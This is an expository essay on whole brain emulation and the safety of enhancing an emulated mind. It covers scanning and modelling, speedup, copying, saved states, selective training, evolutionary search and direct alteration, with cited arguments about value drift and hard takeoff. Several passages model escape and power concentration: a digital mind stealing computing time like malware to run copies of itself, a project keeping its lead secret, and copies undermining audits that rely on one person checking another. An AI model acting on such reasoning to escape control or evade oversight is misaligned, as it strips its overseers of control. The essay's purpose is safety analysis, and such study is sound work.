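# Whole brain emulation and the safety of enhancing an emulated mind

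## What a brain emulation is and what could be added to it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular brain as a computer program. The program would reproduce the brain's components and their interactions closely enough to think and act as that brain would. The running mind is called an emulation. Popular writers call the process "mind uploading" and the result an "upload". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the technical idea in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a workshop at Oxford University. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the progress since then. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, and the closest models are of animals as small as a worm or a fly.

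An emulation of a human would start with human abilities. Because it would be software, people could speed it up, copy it and edit it, which they can hardly do with a living brain. A series of such changes might give the emulation abilities far beyond any human's. The safety problem is that the same changes might also alter other things about the mind.

### From a brain to a program

Researchers first record the living brain's activity with electrodes, or with fluorescent indicators that show which neurons are active. They can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the others respond. In the scheme that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers use these recordings to set the model's parameters, and later to check whether the finished model behaves as the brain did.

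The next step is to map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope, which can resolve individual synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to one another). Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that a scan would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes other routes, such as tiny devices that each learn to mimic one neuron and then replace it. A scan from outside the skull would spare the brain, but Chalmers saw no near-term technology that could do it in enough detail.

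A connectome alone is not enough to run an emulation. Electron microscopy shows where two neurons connect but reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly one drives the other. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve its synapses, keeps molecular labels in place and may supply some of this information. Recordings of neural activity could supply more, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron of a mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, then applying the result to larger brains. Many of the parameters in a human emulation would then be estimates, so the copy could differ from the original in temperament or judgement before anyone tried to improve it.

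The modellers then assign equations to every part. They may model a neuron as an integrate-and-fire unit, which sums its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, or with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through the cell's ion channels. A synapse may have a fixed strength or a plasticity rule, which changes its strength based on the history of the signals that pass through it. An emulation needs plasticity to keep learning as the original did.

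Finally, an emulation needs a body, simulated or robotic, whose senses feed the model and whose movements carry out its commands. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain and some parts of the body will be enough, and they see emulation itself as a way to test such assumptions. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human-scale model needs about 10^19 calculations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) reports the roadmap's range for running an emulation in real time as 10^18 to 10^25 calculations per second. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much detail the model must contain.

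### Emulating a brain and imitating its behaviour

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

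Sandberg and Bostrom put the same distinction into symbols. Let a brain have the state x(t) at time t, receive inputs I, and produce outputs O(t). Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that turns one state into the next and g is the rule that turns a state into behaviour. A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same as f once each state of the one system has been paired with a state of the other. Taken strictly, no program could meet this standard for a brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a tiny initial error grows until the two histories have nothing in common. The authors therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than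 the brain's own noise. Such an emulation would not do exactly what the original would have done, but it would do something the original might have done.

The distinction between emulation and imitation matters more for an enhanced mind than for an ordinary one, because enhancement puts a mind in situations its original never faced. An imitation is least reliable in those situations, since it has learned the original's outputs without their causes. Its good conduct in familiar surroundings is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with superhuman abilities. An emulation gives better reason for trust because it also copies the causes of the original's good conduct, but that reason weakens as soon as someone alters those causes.

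Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to have, at minimum, nearly all of the neurons, an accurate connectome down to the synapses, a diversity of cell types, a working model of each neuron, and time steps fine enough to follow its firing. A model can meet these requirements without being a good emulation, so its faithfulness to the original has to be measured separately. Brain-like AI, also known as neuromorphic AI, falls outside the definition because it borrows principles from the brain without copying any individual. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), notes that an AI built from only a few insights about brains might be very unlike a human.

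### Copying without understanding

An engineer can write an emulator for an old games console without knowing how any of its games work. The emulator needs only the contents of the console's memory and the rules by which the processor turns one state into the next. Sandberg and Bostrom argue similarly that the builders of a brain emulation need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change. If thinking depends on rhythms that arise when many neurons fire together, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms, even if nobody knew they mattered.

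This works only if the builders can stop at some level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation, meaning that events above a certain scale do not depend on the details below it. Computers meet the condition because their logic does not depend on the path of each electron, but predicting the large eddies in turbulent water requires modelling the small ones. If brains are like turbulent water in this way, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants placed the necessary detail somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry of cell metabolism. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still count among the open questions the importance of hormones, non-neuronal brain cells, and signalling chemicals that act on many neurons at once.

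The builders of an emulation must still understand the brain well enough to know which data to collect and to recognise a failure, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulation to require broad knowledge of low-level processes and a little knowledge of high-level ones. That is much less than knowing how the brain produces a plan or a preference.

Enhancing an emulation would be difficult because people could create one by copying a brain without understanding it. The emulation could then run for years without anyone, itself included, knowing which circuits hold its values. Sotala points out that a mind must understand its own architecture to know which changes are sensible. Designers could build an artificial intelligence from scratch to be easy to read and modify, whereas an emulation would inherit the brain's evolved architecture. It could partly compensate by testing each change on thousands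 or millions of copies and deleting those that turned out badly. Sotala concedes that some changes might cause unforeseen long-term problems, and he proposes testing each copy intensively over an extended period.

### Self-modification and superintelligence

Self-modification means that a mind, or a copy of it, changes the structure or parameters that produce its thinking. Ordinary learning also changes a brain's synapses, but it follows rules the brain already has, whereas self-modification sets the synapses directly or rewrites the rules. If each improved mind makes the next improvement, and ability rises rapidly as a result, the process is called an intelligence explosion.

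Such a process could end in superintelligence, a mind or group of minds that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms, and *Superintelligence 5*, a later instalment of the same reading group, summarises them.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together. It grows by adding minds or by organising them better, and it suits tasks that people can divide into parts.
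- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, as much human thinking is beyond other animals, and it need not be any faster.

The forms have different strengths. The reading group gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one. Speed also changes subjective time, so an emulation running at double speed experiences two seconds for each second on the clock.

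Given enough hardware, an unaltered emulation could reach the first two forms, but it seems unlikely to reach the third without changes to the brain model. Bostrom holds, however, that each form could eventually produce the others, and a large population of fast, unaltered emulations would be well placed to do the research that alteration requires. Safety at the early steps therefore does not guarantee safety later.

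### The possible extensions, in order

*Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, from AI Impacts, reprints a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom names ten advantages of digital minds. Several apply directly to emulations. An experimenter could add neurons to one area of the cortex, or make the existing ones more or less excitable, and observe the effect, which would be far harder in a living brain. Sotala adds changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering. Sotala also describes a gentler method that uses a saved copy, a stored state from which an emulation can restart. Operators could save a worker while it was rested and motivated, run it until it tired, and then return to the saved copy. Another of Bostrom's advantages, exchanging memories as files, would come later for emulations than for other digital minds. Early emulations could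 not do this because no two brains store memories in the same format.

The table arranges the extensions by how far each reaches into the mind.

| Extension | What happens | Does it leave the mind as it was? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faster running | The same program takes more steps per second | Yes |
| 2. More copies | Several emulations start from one state and then lead separate lives | Yes, though experience then makes the copies differ |
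| 3. Restoring and selecting states | Operators restart the mind from saved copies and choose which ones to run | Yes, though the operators decide which version of it continues |
| 4. Attached software tools | The mind uses databases, calculators or other programs through its ordinary senses and actions | Yes, while the tools stay outside the brain model |
| 5. Altered parameters | Someone changes the excitability of neurons or the strength of synapses | No |
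| 6. Added neurons | New cells join a chosen area of the brain model | No |
| 7. Evolutionary search | Experimenters make many varied copies, test them, keep the best and repeat | No |
| 8. Redesign | Engineers, or the mind itself, replace parts of the brain model with new modules and algorithms | No |

The main boundary is between attaching tools to an emulation and altering its parameters. Before that boundary, every running emulation is one that the original brain might have become, given the same experiences. Evolutionary search comes near the end of the list because it can accumulate many alterations without anyone knowing why the selected copies did better. Only redesign requires an understanding of how the mind works, which people can build an emulation without having.

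### The safety question

Sotala thinks the central risk of digital minds is that they could have goals very different from humanity's and more power to achieve them than humanity has. He thinks that probably only a narrow subset of possible goals would lead to results that people would welcome. Designers who build an AI from scratch have to give it goals within that subset, whereas an emulation begins with the values of a human being. This is part of the appeal for some of the field's supporters. Zanichelli and colleagues say that one motive for the research is the hope that AI with a brain's architecture would be easier to align with human values.

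Human values do not guarantee good conduct, as the history of absolute rulers shows, and much would depend on whose brain was emulated first. Those values are at least of a familiar kind, but they might not survive the extensions. This failure is called value drift, a change in what a mind wants that its earlier self did not choose and would not approve.

The starting point also depends on the quality of the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an individual emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills and responds as that person would. Only an individual emulation would let anyone infer its values from the person's known character. Lower-fidelity copies might do some human tasks well but be alien in other respects, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes, and there would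 then be little to preserve when enhancing them.

Philosophers dispute whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious but is unsure whether it would be the same person. The safety argument depends on how an emulation behaves, and a powerful one with altered motives would be equally dangerous whether or not it was conscious.

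## Extending an emulation without altering its mind

Speeding up an emulation, copying it or restarting it from a saved copy does not change the rule by which one state of the mind leads to the next. But the mind's inputs change a great deal, because a mind that runs at a thousand times human speed, or works beside a thousand copies of itself, has experiences no human has had.

### Running faster

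Chemistry limits how fast a living brain can run. Practice can make someone quicker at a task, but it cannot make neurons fire a thousand times as often. An emulation is software, so, as Salamon (2011) points out, it can think faster whenever someone moves it to faster hardware. A mind only 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than a month on them each year, as Sotala notes. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation could do about two years and nine months of thinking in one calendar day.

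Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, applies this to an arms race. She says the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with the same lead ran its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures, or 400 years at 100 times human speed.

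Those figures assume that the work consists entirely of thinking. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows what happens when it does not. If a fraction p of a job can go n times faster and the rest cannot, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose researchers spend a tenth of a project waiting for experiments, deliveries and human signatures. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would finish the project only about ten times faster, so the four-year lead would allow about 40 years of such work at human speed. *New report*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's summary of his study of intelligence explosions, raises the question of how much the tools for sensing and handling the physical world would slow fast thinkers down. Fast emulations would have their greatest advantage in mathematics and programming, which need little of that equipment and are useful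 for designing AI.

The hardware has a similar limit. Sotala introduces Amdahl's law because recent computers have gained more from extra processors than from faster ones. If 99% of the work of running an emulation can be divided among processors, a thousand of them run it 91 times faster than one, and no number of them can run it 100 times faster. Brains work in parallel, so the share that can be divided may be very high, but the processors would still have to exchange signals at every time step.

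Emulated engineers might also design faster computers and then run on them. If the first generation of chips took two years to design and each generation doubled the engineers' speed, the next generations would take one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. But if manufacturing added six months of calendar time to each generation, speed could never double more than twice a year.

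### Copying

Producing a human worker takes nine months of pregnancy and two or three decades of raising and educating them. Nobody can shorten this by transferring an expert's knowledge, because it is spread across synapses that no instrument can read from one living brain and write into another. An emulation's knowledge is stored in a file, so once one emulation has learned to design chips, every copy made from it afterwards can design them too, and the only further cost is the hardware.

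That hardware can run more emulations or faster ones. A machine that could run 1,000 emulations at human speed could instead run ten at 100 times human speed, or one at 1,000 times. All three yield 1,000 subjective years of work per calendar year. The hardware requirements differ somewhat, since every copy needs its own memory and a single fast emulation needs quicker links between processors. The usefulness of the work differs more, since a long proof in which each step depends on the last needs one fast mind. *New report* mentions Garry Kasparov's chess match against "the World", which Kasparov won with far fewer people on his side.

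Early emulations would be hard to smuggle out of a laboratory. Sotala estimates that a digital mind that stole computing time as successfully as the best malware authors could run 12,000 copies of itself. He assumes personal computers a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and a mind that needs 10^13 calculations per second. At the low end of the roadmap's range, an emulation needs 10^18, a hundred thousand times as many, so the same stolen computers would run a single emulation at about an eighth of human speed. This protection would weaken as computers improved or as engineers made the emulation more efficient.

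### Saving, restoring and training

Operators could halt an emulation between two time steps and resume it years later, and it would notice no gap. Nobody can pause a living brain this way, because its cells begin to die within minutes without blood. Nor can anyone return it to how it was a week ago, because its synapses keep changing, even during sleep.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer could use saved copies to raise output as well as to keep a worker rested. Operators would find the moment when the emulation worked best, start a copy from that moment for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If the task needed background reading, one copy would do the reading first, and the operators would save that copy and start the others from it. Shulman thinks the method might multiply output severalfold on tasks that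 take less than an hour. Much of the gain would come from longer working hours, because a person who works eight hours a day is idle for two thirds of the time, while fresh copies could work continuously.

Deleting a copy erases whatever it learned, and only the work it handed over remains. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Shulman On Superorgs* that an organisation built from short-lived copies of one central mind would innovate much less. Copies that are kept adapt to different tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their skills.

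Training could improve a mind cumulatively. Operators could start thousands or millions of copies from one state, teach each differently and compare the results, which a teacher cannot do with a single pupil. In Shulman's scheme, they test the copies, use the best as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest. The copies improve through ordinary learning rather than self-modification. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies would on average score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. A thousandfold increase in copies would therefore raise the top score only modestly, and some of that score would be luck. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-year course for 1,000 copies would take less than nine hours, but it would need enough hardware to run a million emulations at human speed.

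Selecting for performance can also select for traits that the test does not measure. A course might produce the best engineers by making them obsessive or unusually obedient, and the next generation would inherit these traits. This could happen without any change to the brain model, since people with unaltered brains can become fanatics.

### Teams of copies

Copies of one person start with the same memories and concepts, so they should misunderstand each other less than strangers do. They might also be more willing to make sacrifices for the group. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Someone who thinks deletion matters little while other copies survive could join one without any change to the brain. In a 2009 survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the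 view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. He admits that the question was about a person's successor, whereas a member of a superorganism would have to accept deletion for the sake of copies that are more like siblings.

Hanson doubts that shared values would give copies much of an advantage. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade already coordinate people who do not share values, and that keeping values uniform in a large group takes a lot of resources. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to the terms under which each copy would live and end. He accepts that copies of one intensively trained worker would cooperate a little more easily.

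Copies also share their original's blind spots. If a thousand copies of one engineer approve a design, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of a thousand different engineers.

### Which advantages an unaltered mind can have

Sotala groups the possible advantages of digital minds under hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and freedom from human handicaps. The table lists these advantages, with an assessment of how far each is available to an emulation whose brain model stays the same.

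| Advantage | Open to an unaltered emulation? |
|---|---|
| Faster thought | Yes, if the hardware allows it |
| More parallel processing and memory | Only as more copies; a larger working memory would need a different brain |
| Better algorithms | Only where the new code computes the same mind more cheaply |
| New mental modules, including new senses | No |
| Control over motivation | Partly, by restarting from a rested state |
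| Copying | Yes |
| Perfect cooperation | Only if the original person's attitudes permit it |
| Better communication | Partly, because copies share concepts |
| Transfer of skills | Only by copying the whole mind |
| Freedom from errors caused by limited computation or false assumptions | Only as far as training can correct them |
| Freedom from the habit of treating other minds as human | Only as far as training can correct it |
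| Freedom from beliefs held for social benefit | Only as far as training can correct them |

Speed and copying are the only two that an unaltered emulation gets in full, and both depend on hardware.

### Spare hardware and the first months

The first months would depend on whether scanning, neuroscience or computing was the last to become good enough.

If computing power were the last requirement to be met, the first emulation would barely run. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints a 2008 online debate in which James Miller, a guest contributor, describes this case. A group with $300 million rents about $3 billion worth of computer hardware for a thousand off-peak hours. Its emulation needs perhaps ten seconds to do one second of human thinking, so the rental gives it 100 subjective hours, or about four days. The emulation would do no useful work, but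 Miller expects governments to start spending trillions once they see that cheap emulations are coming.

If scanning or neuroscience were the last piece to be ready, the necessary computers would already be cheap. Sotala calls this a hardware overhang. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and the software arrives twenty years after a million dollars first buys enough hardware to run one emulation at human speed. A million dollars would then buy 1,024 times as much hardware. The first emulation could run at about 1,000 times human speed from the start, gaining 83 subjective years a month, or its owners could run a thousand copies at human speed.

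*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg's blog post about a talk he gave with Shulman, concludes that an early transition to machine intelligence would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. Salamon's figure of 4,000 years also depends on spare hardware, since without it a four-year lead provides only about four years. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^18 calculations per second in 2022, while scanning and modelling have not progressed beyond very small animals. A hardware overhang has begun to build if the low end of the roadmap's range is right, but computing power may still be the last requirement to be met if an emulation needs 10^25 calculations per second.

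### How abrupt the change would be

Hanson opened this part of the 2008 debate with the post "Emulations Go Foom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in ability). In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups attempt an emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. One succeeds, but its rivals are hardly more than a year behind. The leader then looks for shortcuts that make the emulation cheaper to run, checking each time that it stays sane. Savings become harder to find after the first few orders of magnitude. When an emulation costs well below the wages of the workers it could replace, some project starts selling copies, and customers and regulators take months or years to adjust. The economy settles into faster growth, as it did after farming and industry appeared, and no single group takes over.

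Shulman replied the same day in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". He pointed out that the leader could put its first cheap emulations to work on improving emulations. From then on the supply of hardware, rather than of experts, would limit progress. Shulman gives a small model of this. Let s be the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the design, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

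ds/dt = h · e(s).

A thousand human engineers would accumulate 5,000 researcher-years in five years. A million copies working at human speed would add another 5,000 in less than two days. Rearranging the equation gives the time needed as (1/h) ∫ ds/e(s), with the integral running from s₀ to s₁. Ten times the hardware therefore cuts the time to a tenth, whatever the form of e. Whether progress accelerates depends on e. If e grows in proportion to s, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals. If e grows more slowly than s, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it grows faster, each takes less time. Shulman thought that steady growth would require a coincidence and that a large stock of hardware would cause an explosion. Hanson expected the easy gains to run out soon, which would mean that e flattens.

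Progress in other software gives Shulman some support. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which better algorithms improved performance 43,000-fold between 1988 and 2003, compared with about 1,000-fold from better hardware. But mathematicians understood that problem well, whereas people could build an emulation without understanding the brain it copies. The model also treats a million researchers working for a day as equal to a thousand working for a thousand days, which cannot be right when researchers have to wait for each other's results.

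Hanson answered that the true cost of using an emulation for research is its opportunity cost, the rent its owner could have earned from it elsewhere. Selling emulations would make the leader rich, but rivals with money could invest in research too. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that the leader would get far more research for each dollar while it alone knew how to make cheap emulations, and that it would lose this advantage if selling them gave the design away. Hanson's argument works well once anyone can rent an emulation. Before that, the outcome depends on how long the leader can keep its secret. Hanson expected leaks, but Shulman noted that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months. With enough spare hardware, that might be long enough, since three months at 1,000 times human speed is 250 subjective years.

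Yudkowsky doubted the assumption in Hanson's scenario that engineers could make an emulation thousands of times cheaper without understanding it. He thought that anyone who could do so without driving it insane could also upgrade it. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. If he is right, engineers could discard the excess and leave the mind as it was. But each shortcut changes the program, and a check for sanity might miss a small change in judgement or sympathy. Mass copying may therefore depend on changes that unintentionally alter the mind.

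### Whether an unchanged mind is a safe one

The argument for safety is that a decent person who thinks faster, or exists in several copies, is still a decent person. This is a good reason to expect an emulation to have a familiar character at first, but a weaker reason to expect that character to last after the emulation has run for a long time in strange conditions.

For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a one-second pause lasts almost 17 minutes, so it could not hold a normal conversation with anyone outside. An eight-hour night without an operator would last 11 months. Long solitary confinement harms many prisoners, and a fast emulation left alone would be in a similar situation. Its operators could run other emulations at the same speed to keep it company, which takes more hardware, or slow it down whenever it talked to people and lose some of the speed. A small group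 might be enough company, since people lived in small bands for most of human history, but nobody has tested whether it would be enough for one mind over centuries.

A fast emulation also needs a simulated body and surroundings that run at its own speed. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain corrects the movement using signals from sight and touch that arrive within a fraction of a second. If a brain model at 1,000 times human speed controlled an ordinary robot, a signal that took a fifth of a second would seem to take more than three minutes. Sleep, hunger, hormones and the daily rhythm have to keep pace as well. If the modellers tied the daily rhythm to an ordinary clock by mistake, the error would be invisible at human speed, but at 1,000 times that speed one cycle would last a thousand subjective days.

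Nobody knows how a human mind would cope with so much time. The longest-lived person on record reached 122, and 4,000 years is about 33 times as long. Operators could restart the emulation before it became unstable, but it would then lose what it had learned since the last save. They could also run a test copy at high speed, so that a problem that takes fifty subjective years to appear would show up after 18 days. The test would have to resemble the later work, though, and operators at human speed could read only a tiny part of what the copy had thought and done.

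Copying an emulation can multiply a failure. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky warned of smart people who seem nice at first and then all slowly go insane in the same way. Different people tend to break down at different times and for different reasons, but copies with the same history and work might break down together, leaving none of them fit to notice.

Copying also multiplies one person's power, even if every copy stays sane. A human conspirator has to recruit others, who may refuse or inform the authorities, whereas copies begin with the same purpose and secrets. Shulman argued that the first project could replace thousands of hired experts with millions of workers who initially shared the same aims. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideological movements split, and that projects seeking profit would mostly choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power rather than their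 loyalty. Shulman thought governments would seize such a project and scan people they trusted. In either case, safeguards that rely on one person checking another, such as an audit or a second signature, would offer little protection if both people were copies of the same original.

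## Altering the emulated brain step by step

Running an emulated mind faster or making many copies of it doesn't change its working memory or blind spots. Enhancing it further requires changing the brain model itself. Such changes are physically easy to make in software, and most of the disagreement is about how much knowledge it takes to make good ones.

### Why software is easier to alter than tissue

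In an emulation, the strength of a synapse is a number in memory, and a program can replace that number without changing any others. No instrument can set one chosen synapse in a living human brain to a chosen strength. A surgeon can remove tissue but cannot put it back. A drug reaches the brain through the blood, so it acts on every region that has the right receptors, and it wears off as the body breaks it down.

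Operators can also undo a change, but putting the old number back does not remove what the mind learned in the meantime, because that learning altered many other synapses. Restoring the mind completely requires a copy saved before the change, and that copy lacks everything the mind has learned since.

Experimenters could test an alteration to an emulated brain with a better control than medicine can offer. Doctors compare treated patients with untreated ones who differ from them in genes and history, so they need large groups to detect a small effect. With an emulation, experimenters could start two copies from one saved state, alter one, and give both the same inputs and random numbers. Any early difference between the copies would then come from the alteration. Later differences would be harder to interpret, because chaos in the brain magnifies small changes.

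Experimenters could also use copies to test changes in combination. Twenty changes, each either present or absent, make 1,048,576 combinations, which could be covered by the millions of test copies Sotala has in mind. Forty changes make more than a trillion combinations, so experimenters would need a theory, or a search that skips most of the possibilities.

A living brain also has little room to grow. It makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it uses 60% (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008, *The Wisdom of Nature*). A baby's head must also fit through the birth canal. An emulated brain has no skull and needs no blood supply, so the main limit on its size is the cost of computing. However, increasing size alone may not improve cognition much. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of *The Wisdom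 of Nature*, puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in humans at about 0.4, so size accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in ability.

Full access to an emulated brain's state depends on the hardware. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined emulated brains with extra wiring to read and change that state. Ordinary computer memory already allows this, but specialised chips with the brain's connections built into their circuits might not.

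### Joining a tool to the brain

An emulation can use a simulated calculator by pressing its keys and reading its display. This requires no knowledge of neuroscience, but it helps the emulation no more than a calculator helps a person.

A closer connection would bypass the eyes and fingers. Suppose engineers choose sixty emulated neurons whose activity the emulation can learn to control, and divide them into six groups of ten, one for each digit of two three-digit numbers. Each neuron in a group stands for a digit from 0 to 9, and a small program selects the digit whose neuron is firing most. When the groups represent 347 and 892, the program multiplies the numbers and makes neurons in six other groups fire in the pattern for 309,524. At first the emulation would not understand these signals. It would have to practise producing the input patterns and recognising the output, much as people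 learn to type without looking at the keys.

The engineers would need to know which neurons can carry the signals, but not how the brain does arithmetic. Hanson observes in *If Uploads Come First* that the brain evolved in a similar way, mainly by adding new modules around old systems that stayed the same. But this calculator is no longer fully outside the mind, because it makes neurons fire and the surrounding synapses adapt to it. Removing it after years of use would not restore the original brain.

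More ambitious tools would require more knowledge. Sotala discusses Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, although the light reaching the eye differs. A sense for code would similarly let a mind recognise that two differently written programs produce the same sequence of numbers. Its designers would have to work out which features of code stay constant across such programs and how to deliver them to the parts of the brain that reason.

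### Simulated drugs and altered synapses

Caffeine works mainly by blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up during waking hours and dampens neural activity. If the brain model represents those receptors, engineers can simulate a dose by weakening their response by, say, 30%. They can limit the simulated drug to one region and keep its strength constant for as long as they want. If the model contains only neurons and synapses, without receptors, they would have to imitate the drug's overall effect by making neurons more excitable. Either way, they would need to know beforehand how the drug acts on cells, but they could learn how it affects thinking by trying it.

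Synapses allow finer changes. Engineers could weaken every inhibitory synapse in one area by 2%, and they would only need to know which synapses are inhibitory. To write a skill or a memory into the brain, they would have to choose values for a great many individual synapses. Even with access to all of the roughly 10^14 synapses in a human brain, they would not know which ones to change, because nobody knows how the brain encodes skills or memories.

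Shulman expects most experiments of this kind to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Some changes that look harmless may have hidden drawbacks. Sotala describes editing a brain's state to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. But boredom also leads people to abandon methods that are not working, and a worker who never felt it might repeat a failed approach for months.

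### Adding neurons

Engineers could enlarge a brain area without disturbing it at first by duplicating each neuron and halving the strength of the connections that both twins send out. The twins receive the same inputs and fire together, so the neurons they connect to still receive the same total signal. Slight random differences between the twins would then let them learn to do different work. Doubling the neurons this way quadruples the connections within the area, because both copies of each sending neuron must connect to both copies of each receiving neuron. The computation needed to run the area therefore grows faster than its size.

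Sotala suggests that more parallel processing could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind consider more things at once. But an adult brain might not use extra neurons this way. Much of the brain's wiring forms in childhood, under growth rules that a scan of an adult might not capture. Engineers would need to know those rules, and they might have to take the enlarged brain through something like a second childhood.

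They would also need to know how the rest of the brain depends on the area. The frontal cortex is larger relative to the rest of the brain in humans than in other apes, but Yudkowsky warned in 2009 against concluding from this that further enlargement is promising. He drew on Terrence Deacon's argument in *The Symbolic Species* that an area's relative size affects which signals dominate the whole brain. Enlarging the frontal cortex might therefore improve thinking but also cause its signals to override those from other areas.

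### Evolutionary search

Experimenters who do not know which changes would help can search for them by trial and error. They select among copies, as in Shulman's training scheme, but vary the brains instead of the lessons. They give each of a thousand copies its own small random alterations, such as making one area 1% larger and one class of synapse 2% weaker, then test the copies and make the next thousand from the best one. They do not need to know why it did best, but the alterations must be mild enough that some variants still work, and the test must measure the ability they want.

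At 1,000 times human speed, testing a generation for one subjective year takes about 8.8 hours, so fifty generations take about 18 days. Fifty generations would take 72 minutes if each test lasted one subjective day, and about six months if each lasted ten subjective years. Short tests are risky because a one-day test would always miss a mental illness that takes years to develop.

Even at the low end of the roadmap's range, running a thousand copies at 1,000 times human speed would require 10^24 calculations per second, about a million times what the fastest supercomputers of 2022 could do. If the hardware could run the thousand copies only at human speed, the fifty generations would take fifty years.

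Even that would be fast compared with natural selection. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from one in ten thousand people to half the population, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation. In an artificial search, experimenters who find a better variant can base the entire next generation on it.

A simple formula shows what the search depends on. Let m be the average harm that the alterations do, σ the spread of true ability among the variants (their standard deviation), and ρ the correlation between test scores and true ability. If ability and scores follow bell curves, the expected gain per generation is

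iρσ − m,

where i is the top score's distance above the mean in standard deviations, about 3.2 for a thousand copies. Suppose that m and σ are both one point on a scale like IQ, and that ρ is 0.5. Each generation then gains about 0.6 points, and fifty generations gain about 30. If ρ is only 0.3, the average harm cancels the benefit of selection and the search goes nowhere. A better test would usually be a cheaper remedy than more copies.

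These figures assume that m and σ stay constant. If the easy improvements run out, or if an altered brain tolerates further changes less well, the gains shrink and may turn into losses. Fifty generations of a thousand copies would also produce 50,000 variants, many of them damaged minds, because the average alteration does harm. As with trained copies, the search could change traits that the tests miss, including the mind's values.

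Longer generations would give each improved mind more time to study the search and to choose better alterations instead of making them at random. Experimenters could also stop after a modest gain and ask the improved minds to find a safer method. Unaltered emulations running at the same speed could watch the search closely, since they would experience fifty generations as fifty years.

### Redesign by a mind that understands itself

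Random search involves making small changes and observing the results, but a mind that understood its own brain could plan large changes. Yudkowsky describes a superior intelligence changing one part of a brain while also adjusting the five parts that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. This requires knowing what every affected part does, at every level from cells to thoughts.

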